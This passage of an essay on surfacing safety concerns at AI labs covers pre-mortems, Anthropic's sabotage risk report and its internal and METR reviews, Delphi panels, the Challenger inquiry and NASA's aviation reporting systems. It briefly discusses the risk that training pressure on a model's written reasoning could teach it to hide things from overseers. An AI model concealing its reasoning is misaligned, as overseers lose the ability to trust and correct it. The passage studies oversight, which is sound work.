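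These people worked alone on their own goals, and a team may behave differently. Still, staff at a lab could have the same habit. If asked to imagine why a release ended in catastrophe, they might write that criminals stole the model or a competitor forced them to hurry, and leave out that their own team skipped a test.

### Anthropic's named critics

Anthropic has tried another way of making criticism somebody's job. In October 2025 it published a report on the risk that its models, acting on their own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for those that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later require. In it, Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, as people might in a pre-mortem, and argued that each was unlikely.

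*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names its four authors and its two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team conducted the review. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader calls the team a "second line of defense". Other staff test the models and build the safeguards, and his team looks for flaws in their work. The team gives its feedback to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decisions.

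According to Anthropic (2025), the internal reviewers, the company's technical staff in general and METR, which wrote a separate outside review, could all read everything that was cut from the public version. Anthropic also asked the internal reviewers and METR whether the cuts were appropriate. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author says the internal team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote what was basically a critique.

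Anthropic published both reviews. In each, the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and that more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements. They listed possible improvements in an appendix and published without waiting for a consensus. That was a good choice because readers can see where informed people disagreed.

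An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those twelve were new, so more than eleven of the original issues did not appear in the final version.

A reviewer can uncover mistakes by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide things. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. It acknowledged that staff had misunderstood one another and that this became clear only because of METR's questions. Confidentiality alone would not have corrected the mistake, since staff can misunderstand one another even when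 nobody is afraid to speak.

METR also wanted to hear from employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could then contact volunteers and other staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account didn't substantially conflict with the company's. One interview is very little evidence, and a worried employee might not answer a call that her employer had posted. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic said it had received no reports that it had broken its scaling policy in ways related to sabotage, but employees may have noticed problems they didn't report.

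The Stress-Testing Team also reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) saw a draft of that review. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a review by an instance of Claude that had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude owns no shares in Anthropic, but the company trains it. Staff who know that Claude reads their channels may also become more careful about what they write there.

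Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of these reports (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

### An assigned critic or an anonymous contributor

Hubinger is willing to sound alarming, as he showed when he backed Coxon in public. His estimate of the danger from AI in general doesn't conflict with his team's view that one model posed very little risk in 2025. But a company chooses and pays its internal critics, and it could choose less outspoken ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) plans for at least one "disinterested" outside reviewer once models can automate or dramatically accelerate its research, and an employee who owns shares isn't disinterested.

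A named critic can read the files, question the authors and answer their objections, but he can't read something nobody wrote down. If Dana noticed the problem with mixed-language requests while testing something else, the Stress-Testing Team might never come across it. An anonymous contributor can report it, but readers then can't tell whether she is an expert who saw the failure or somebody repeating a rumour.

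People may also discount criticism if they know the critic was told to make it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate. In a pre-mortem, the instruction that protects Dana also gives her manager an excuse not to take her seriously. Ziegler and Hubinger had more freedom than a devil's advocate because they could agree with the argument wherever they found it convincing.

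### A confidential pre-mortem before a release

A lab could combine the two by letting anonymous contributors tell named reviewers where to look. The version below is untested on AI researchers. Suppose a lab plans to release a model in six weeks and invites its thirty safety researchers to take part.

In the first week, an outside custodian sends everyone the same briefing and tells them that the model has caused a catastrophe. Before any discussion, each person logs in with a random code and writes down up to three causes. At least one has to be something the company could have controlled, to counter the habit Gandhi found. Having people write individually rather than in groups may lose little. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a pre-mortem individually and those who did one in groups, although with 43 students they could easily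 have missed a difference.

The custodian merges the roughly 90 answers into perhaps 25 causes and rewrites them in the same plain style. Each contributor uses her code to check that the new wording still matches what she meant. Dana's entry becomes "a safeguard fails on some unusual requests", which is safe to circulate but too vague for anyone to fix the safeguard.

The custodian therefore gives the original to a named internal reviewer in a longer list of things to check. The list might include testing the safeguard on misspelled requests, requests in code, very long requests and requests that mix two languages. Only the last item came from a contributor. If the reviewer finds the flaw, he reports it under his own name, and Dana's colleagues needn't learn that anyone pointed him to it. This takes about four times as much testing, and someone who knows that Dana saw the earlier failure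 may still guess the source.

In the second week, everyone rates each cause anonymously, estimating how likely it is to lead to serious harm within two years and how bad the harm would be. They can also answer "I don't know enough to say". The custodian shows them a summary of the ratings and reasons, and they rate the causes again.

The custodian chairs a meeting in the third week. She draws lots to decide who explains each cause and who proposes a remedy, so that explaining a cause doesn't imply having written it. Nobody may ask who wrote a cause. The group then rates the causes a final time, and the results go to the board with the reviewer's findings.

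### What the Delphi method adds

The repeated ratings come from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. In a guide to pre-mortems, the Uncertainty Project suggests a "mini-Delphi" for putting probabilities on the failures people have listed. Panellists answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator summarises the answers, and the panellists revise theirs over several rounds. The panellists don't know who said what, but the coordinator usually does, so the answers are confidential rather than anonymous.

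In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The experts' first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the highest estimate was only about twice the lowest, but nobody ever found out whether the final estimates were more accurate.

Researchers have since tested Delphi on questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of people's separate answers in twelve of sixteen comparisons, less accurate in two and about the same in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about the same in two. These results are fairly good evidence that the rounds improve judgment, although many of the experiments used students and simplified procedures.

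But people also change their answers just to be nearer the majority. In a 2011 study, Bolger and colleagues found that majority opinion was the strongest influence on whether panellists changed their forecasts, even when they could read one another's reasons.

This could badly damage a risk panel. Suppose three of the thirty panelists have seen the mixed-language test and put the chance of serious harm at 20%, while the other 27 say 1%. The average is 2.9% and the median is 1%. If the custodian reports only the median and the three move halfway towards it, their estimate drops to 10.5% and the average to just under 2%. The panelists now agree more closely, but their estimates reflect less of the only direct evidence they had.

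The panel would do better if the 27 learned why the three were worried. A sentence such as "the safeguard missed 8 of 50 mixed-language requests" might persuade them, but it would also narrow its possible sources down to three people. Delphi works best when panellists exchange such details, but a custodian has to remove them. The named reviewer can help here too by repeating the test between rounds and giving the whole panel the result as his own.

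### Stories that identify people, and exercises that change nothing

Free text can identify its author, as the scientists in Anthropic's published interviews discovered, and a failure story is unusually revealing because a good one depends on inside knowledge. Some stories are still useful without the identifying details. The man in Klein's example could have written "the software runs too slowly on the users' machines" without naming the algorithm or the laptop, and the developers could still have offered their shortcut. Dana's story, however, loses its value without such details. If only she knows about the flaw and she doesn't trust the custodian or the reviewer, she won't disclose it in the exercise.

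A lab can also hold a pre-mortem and then release the model as planned. Klein himself co-wrote an unpublished 2019 manuscript, which Gandhi cites, on the misuse of pre-mortems on Wall Street. In the H1N1 experiment, students' confidence rose again once they had written down solutions, and it rose most in the pre-mortem group. Writing down a solution is much easier than carrying it out, so a lab's staff could leave the exercise feeling better about a plan that nobody has changed.

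To find out whether the exercise made a difference, the custodian needs copies of the release plan and the lab's own list of risks, dated before the exercise began. Afterwards, the lab records its decision on each cause, the reasons, who is responsible and the deadline. Suppose 16 of the 25 causes were already on the lab's list and nine were new. The lab tests five of the nine, changes the release plan because of two of those tests, accepts three risks without testing and rejects one cause as implausible. It could publish those numbers without publishing any of the stories. The earlier list shows that the lab hadn't yet found the two problems that changed the plan, though executives might say they would have found them anyway.

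METR already keeps a public record of this kind for Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published both reviews and explained the differences in an appendix. It recommends its review of the earlier version, which covers the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the later review, outsiders could not have told how much the criticism had changed.

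A lab's record should name the people who made the decisions but not those who suggested the causes, because a court could demand the record. Six months after the release, the custodian could ask the contributors, through their codes, whether the company had dealt with the concerns they raised. Dana, for example, would know whether anyone had fixed the safeguard.

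## NASA's slips of paper, incident reports and pilot survey

A pre-mortem can take weeks to plan and run, but in 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman got revealing risk estimates in a few minutes by handing out slips of paper.

Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. A seal in one of the booster rockets had failed. Engineers had worried about the seals before the launch, but senior managers told the commission they had known nothing about the problem. Feynman wondered whether the people working on the shuttle's main engines communicated just as badly, so he asked to meet some of the engineers without their managers. Feynman (1988) recalls in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* that managers came anyway, with a 123-page presentation.

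Feynman gave three engineers and their manager, Mr Lovingood, each a piece of paper and asked for the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The engineers phrased their answers differently, but all three came to about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it and described the checks and studies behind the engine's reliability. Feynman told him he had "weaseled" and asked again. Lovingood put the chance of success at 100%, then added "minus epsilon", meaning minus a tiny amount. When Feynman asked how tiny, he said 1 in 100,000.

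The manager's figure was 500 times lower than the engineers'. If he had announced it before they wrote theirs down, they might have given milder answers or kept quiet. But the slips of paper didn't protect them for long, because everyone in the room could work out who had written what, and Feynman showed the manager the other answers straight away.

Three engineers and one manager are too few to show what NASA's staff believed in general. The engineers worked on the same engine and presumably knew the same test results, so their agreement may be little stronger evidence than a single estimate. They also answered just after an accident. Feynman says the people who worked on the engines always had their fingers crossed during a flight, and that when they saw the shuttle explode they were sure an engine had caused it.

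Other evidence suggests that the gap was real but not universal. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman says that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. For the engines alone, he reports estimates of 1 in 300 from NASA's own engineers and 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer. A safety officer told him that about one in 25 earlier rockets had failed, and that he had used this record to estimate the shuttle's risk at about 1 in 100. When the officer wanted to fit explosive charges to destroy a shuttle if it was falling towards a city, his superiors put the risk at 1 in 100,000. However, Feynman found that engineers and managers communicated well in the shuttle's flight software team.

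The shuttle's flight record settles only part of the argument. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. But neither loss was due to a main engine. If the risk of a fatal engine failure had been 1 in 200 per flight, the chance of completing 135 flights without one would have been about 51%, so the record is compatible with both the engineers' estimate and Lovingood's. NASA also improved the engines after 1986.

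An AI lab could easily repeat the exercise with more people and a custodian to collect the slips. It would ask researchers and executives the same question before they discussed it, then compare the two groups' median answers. Samuel Marks says that concern rises with seniority at Anthropic, so the executives might not be the calmer group.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The people who can fix the flaw Dana found can also damage her career. American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s and dealt with it by giving these powers to separate government agencies.

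On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

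The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. Pilots who report a near miss are often reporting their own mistake, and the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, says the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. By 15 August it had signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA understood aviation but had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding and NASA as custodian.

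Suppose a pilot drifts 500 feet from her assigned altitude and fills in a form describing what happened. A strip at the top of the form is for her name and contact details.

1. NASA stamps the form with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send a warning without her name to whoever can fix it.
2. They combine it with any other reports of the same event and decide whether it needs fuller analysis. If it does, an analyst may phone her with questions.
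3. NASA removes identifying details and posts the strip back to her. It keeps no copy.
4. After a final check, the edited account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes these steps. At first the pilot has only confidentiality, because NASA knows who she is. Once NASA returns the identifying strip to her, she is close to anonymous, though a colleague might still recognise the story. Analysts therefore have to ask their questions early, while they still know whom to call. Boston College, by contrast, kept the key linking its Belfast tapes to the interviewees for years, until a court could demand it.

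The strip is also her proof that she filed a report. If the FAA learns of the altitude error from radar data, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). She must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or cases that reveal a lack of competence. If her report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name on it.

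These exceptions limit what NASA can learn from the system. A pilot has good reason to report that she nearly landed on the wrong runway, but much less reason if she damaged the aircraft in the process. The exceptions are at least clear enough for her to know before she writes anything whether she is protected, a warning that participants in the Belfast Project did not have.

The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA helped create the system and has an interest in its reputation, but pilots evidently believe the claim. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. The total has passed 2.3 million. NASA says it now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026.

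Some reports lead to simple fixes. After one warning, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that a chart and air traffic controllers gave different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA has sent more than 8,150 such warnings, though it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented. It can't order anyone to act on them, and it has limited time for each report. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that only about 20% of reports were fully processed and that funding had been flat since 1997.

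### Why reports can't give rates

The number of reports depends on how often things go wrong and how often people report them. Suppose pilots line up with the wrong runway 1,000 times one year and report 10% of those cases, which makes 100 reports. The next year, a crash puts the subject in the news. Pilots take more care and make the error only 800 times, but they now report 30% of cases. The number of reports rises to 240, even though there were a fifth fewer errors.

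Reports of wrong-runway errors jumped in 2006 after a fatal accident of that type in Kentucky, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The total number of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656. The obvious explanation is that the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, but pilots may also have reported a different share of incidents. To separate these causes, an analyst would need to know the number of flights and the share of incidents that pilots reported, and nobody knows that share. NASA also doesn't verify the reports in its public database, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

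A lab with an internal reporting channel would face the same difficulty. If reports of safety concerns doubled after a well-known researcher resigned, executives couldn't tell whether the models had become more dangerous or the staff more willing to speak up. A fall to zero would be even harder to interpret.

### Asking 25,000 pilots

NASA designed a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), to supply the missing rates. Interviewers would phone a sample of pilots, rather than wait for pilots to come forward, and ask how many hours they had flown and how often they had experienced each of a long list of events, such as bird strikes, severe turbulence or a fire in the cargo hold. The contractor, Battelle, interviewed pilots from spring 2001 to December 2004, and for most of that time it asked about the previous 60 days.

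Before the pilot survey, researchers ran experiments on how pilots remember events and arranged the questions to match. They then tested different ways of asking them on 600 airline pilots. Posted questionnaires cost $67 each and had a 70% response rate, with 4.8% of the questions left blank. Phone interviews cost $85 each and had an 81% response rate, with no questions left blank. Some pilots complained that the reporting period was too short because they wanted to describe something that had happened just before it. A lab that asks about "the past six months" should expect worried staff to report earlier events as if they fell within that period.

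Battelle completed 25,720 interviews with airline pilots, according to GAO. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), which NASA commissioned, puts the number at 25,105, plus 4,777 interviews with other pilots, mainly in private aviation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* gives the cost as more than $11 million over six years, or about $370 per interview, including the years of development.

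The survey's staff often quoted a completion rate of over 80%, which excluded the pilots they never found, almost a quarter of the sample. GAO calculated a response rate of 64% if all the missing pilots were eligible, and 67% if they were eligible at the same rate as the others. The National Research Council estimated 69%. These rates are all far higher than those of the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, but about a third of the pilots still didn't respond, and the staff dropped a planned study of how those pilots differed from the rest.

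Even with 8,000 interviews a year, its target, NASA could detect a 20% change in only about half of the main events. One statistician estimated that detecting trends in total engine failure would require surveying some 40,000 pilots. No AI lab has close to 8,000 safety researchers, so a survey at one lab would have to run for many years to detect trends in rare incidents, or else count more common ones, such as a monitoring system going down.

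### The refusal and the redacted files

NASA never published a full analysis of the pilots' answers. In 2007 it refused an Associated Press reporter's Freedom of Information Act request for the data because, an official explained, the findings could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, soon disowned that reasoning, and a House committee held a hearing in October. AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009) remarks that without the request, the results would probably have stayed in "benign neglect".

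NASA also argued that a determined analyst might identify individual pilots. When GAO reviewed the project, officials gave examples of how this could happen. They also worried that pilots might have thought the promise of confidentiality included the kind of legal protection that ASRS offers. GAO found no evidence either way.

One reason protects pilots, who had been promised confidentiality, and the other protects airlines, which had no promise that the results would be favorable. A lab that doesn't like the results of a staff survey could likewise cite its employees' privacy as a reason to withhold them. Outsiders can test that excuse by asking whether the lab will let an independent researcher see the answers under strict conditions. GAO pointed out that other US agencies already give researchers this kind of access to very sensitive data. The agencies vet researchers, make them sign nondisclosure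 agreements, restrict what they may publish and punish violations.

GAO thought it unlikely that anyone could identify an airline pilot even from the raw answers. Interviewers hadn't asked for dates, airlines or flight numbers, and Battelle kept names in a separate system with no link to the answers. The risk was greater for private pilots, some of whom flew rare types of aircraft.

From December 2007, NASA released several versions of the data with details removed. It reduced interview dates to the year and grouped hours flown into bands. The National Research Council's committee had to work from these files because NASA did not give it the originals.

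Removing the dates obscures one of the survey's most convincing results. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, pilots left the cockpit to deal with disruptive passengers about 800 times per 100,000 flight hours. Afterwards the rate was about 300. The public files group all the interviews from 2001 together. If pilots flew equally often throughout the period, the figure for that year would be about 600, so the sudden drop would look smaller and more gradual. Without the dates, nobody can check whether reports of icing rise in winter either.

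But much of the survey would still be hard to use even if NASA released every original answer. The table separates the damage done in 2007 from the problems the survey already had.

| Problem | Where it came from | Would the original answers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers dated only by year | Redaction | Yes |
| Flight hours grouped into bands | Redaction | Yes |
| No link between an event and the aircraft or date | Questions left out to protect pilots | No, because nobody recorded it |
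| Too many pilots of large aircraft | How Battelle selected the sample | Partly, by giving some answers more weight |
| Impossibly high counts and rounded numbers | Too few checks during interviews | Partly, if analysts can spot the errors |
| Questions pilots couldn't answer | Wording | No |

The sampling problem began with a public list of licensed pilots, who had been able to remove their names since 2000. Battelle identified airline pilots on the list by looking for a flight engineer's certificate, among other qualifications. Modern airliners don't carry a flight engineer, so searching for the certificate favoured older pilots, who tend to fly the largest aircraft. Wide-body jets made up 29% of the aircraft in the survey but 17% in official traffic data, while small aircraft made up 6.5% instead of 19%.

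The National Research Council objected to questions about things a pilot might learn only from an inspection after landing, such as where smoke had come from. Anthropic's question about what a model could do after three months of better tools had a similar weakness, because respondents had to guess.

The most instructive problem is that the survey deliberately didn't link reported events to aircraft, in order to protect privacy. Many pilots flew more than one type during the 60 days, so if a pilot reported two equipment failures, analysts couldn't tell which aircraft had failed, even though the survey was partly meant to find dangerous equipment. Also to protect privacy, Battelle skipped planned follow-up calls to check answers and kept so few records of whom it had sampled that later analysts couldn't properly calculate the survey's margin of error. A custodian could have asked for the aircraft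 type, kept it from the public and let approved researchers use it.

GAO called the project a successful proof of concept whose limitations a new survey could overcome. The National Research Council recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates or trends. These judgments are compatible because GAO was mostly assessing the survey's design, while the council was assessing the data left after redaction. But the council also found impossibly large numbers that redaction can't explain. It acknowledged that trends might still be reliable despite some of the biases, if those biases stayed the same from year to year.

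The council also thought that NASA should have dealt with privacy when it designed the survey. By 2007 the agency could only choose between breaking a promise and removing details that analysts needed. For ASRS, NASA had decided before the first report arrived what it would publish and what it would destroy. A lab should likewise tell respondents in advance exactly which tables it will publish, who may see the rest and when the custodian will delete it. It should also commit to publishing those tables whatever they show.

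### What would carry over to AI labs

Pilots trust ASRS partly because the FAA gave up some of its power to punish them. No agency licenses AI researchers, so none can make Dana the same offer. She is afraid of her employer, and even the FAA's waiver doesn't stop an airline from dismissing a pilot. Whistleblower law would have to protect her from dismissal, and it has the gaps described earlier.

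A regulator that could fine AI companies might offer the waiver to them instead. A lab that promptly reported an unintentional safeguard failure would escape the fine if nobody had been hurt and the lab had a clean record. Managers would then have a reason to want Dana to speak up quickly. The FAA's exceptions would matter even more here, since a rich company might otherwise treat reporting as an easy way to excuse carelessness.

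Finding a custodian without power to punish should be easier. NASA already runs a second confidential system, for railway workers, with the Federal Railroad Administration, so the arrangement can work outside aviation. A university or nonprofit could also serve as custodian if it had secure funding and enough technical knowledge to question Dana before returning her strip.

The small size of the profession is a harder obstacle. In February 2026, ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots. Thousands of people use the same airports and fly the same models of aircraft, so a story about a confusing taxiway could have come from almost any of them. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each has its own safeguards. Removing Dana's name from an account of the mixed-language test would do little to hide her from the two other people who saw it. Her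 company might also regard the account as a trade secret, whereas airlines have little to lose when a pilot reports a badly painted taxiway.

Recent proposals address parts of this. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries and considers near misses, anonymity and whether a regulator or another agency should receive reports. The AI whistleblower office that Beri and Baker discuss in 2026 would be closer to a tip line. California has gone furthest with SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can report them too, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies, and the act has no equivalent of the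 FAA's waiver, so it resembles the FAA's 1975 programme more than the version NASA later ran.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw without METR saying so, but none could veto the public report.

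METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it challenged. NASA doesn't need an airline's permission to receive a pilot's report. An AI incident system would be more independent if employees could contact its custodian directly and no single lab could cut off its funding.

Such a custodian could also warn other labs without retelling Dana's story. It would include mixed-language requests in a longer list of things to test, as in the pre-mortem, and ask every lab to report back within two weeks. The labs would then get the kind of warning that TWA's pilots did not get in the six weeks before Flight 514. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI companies.
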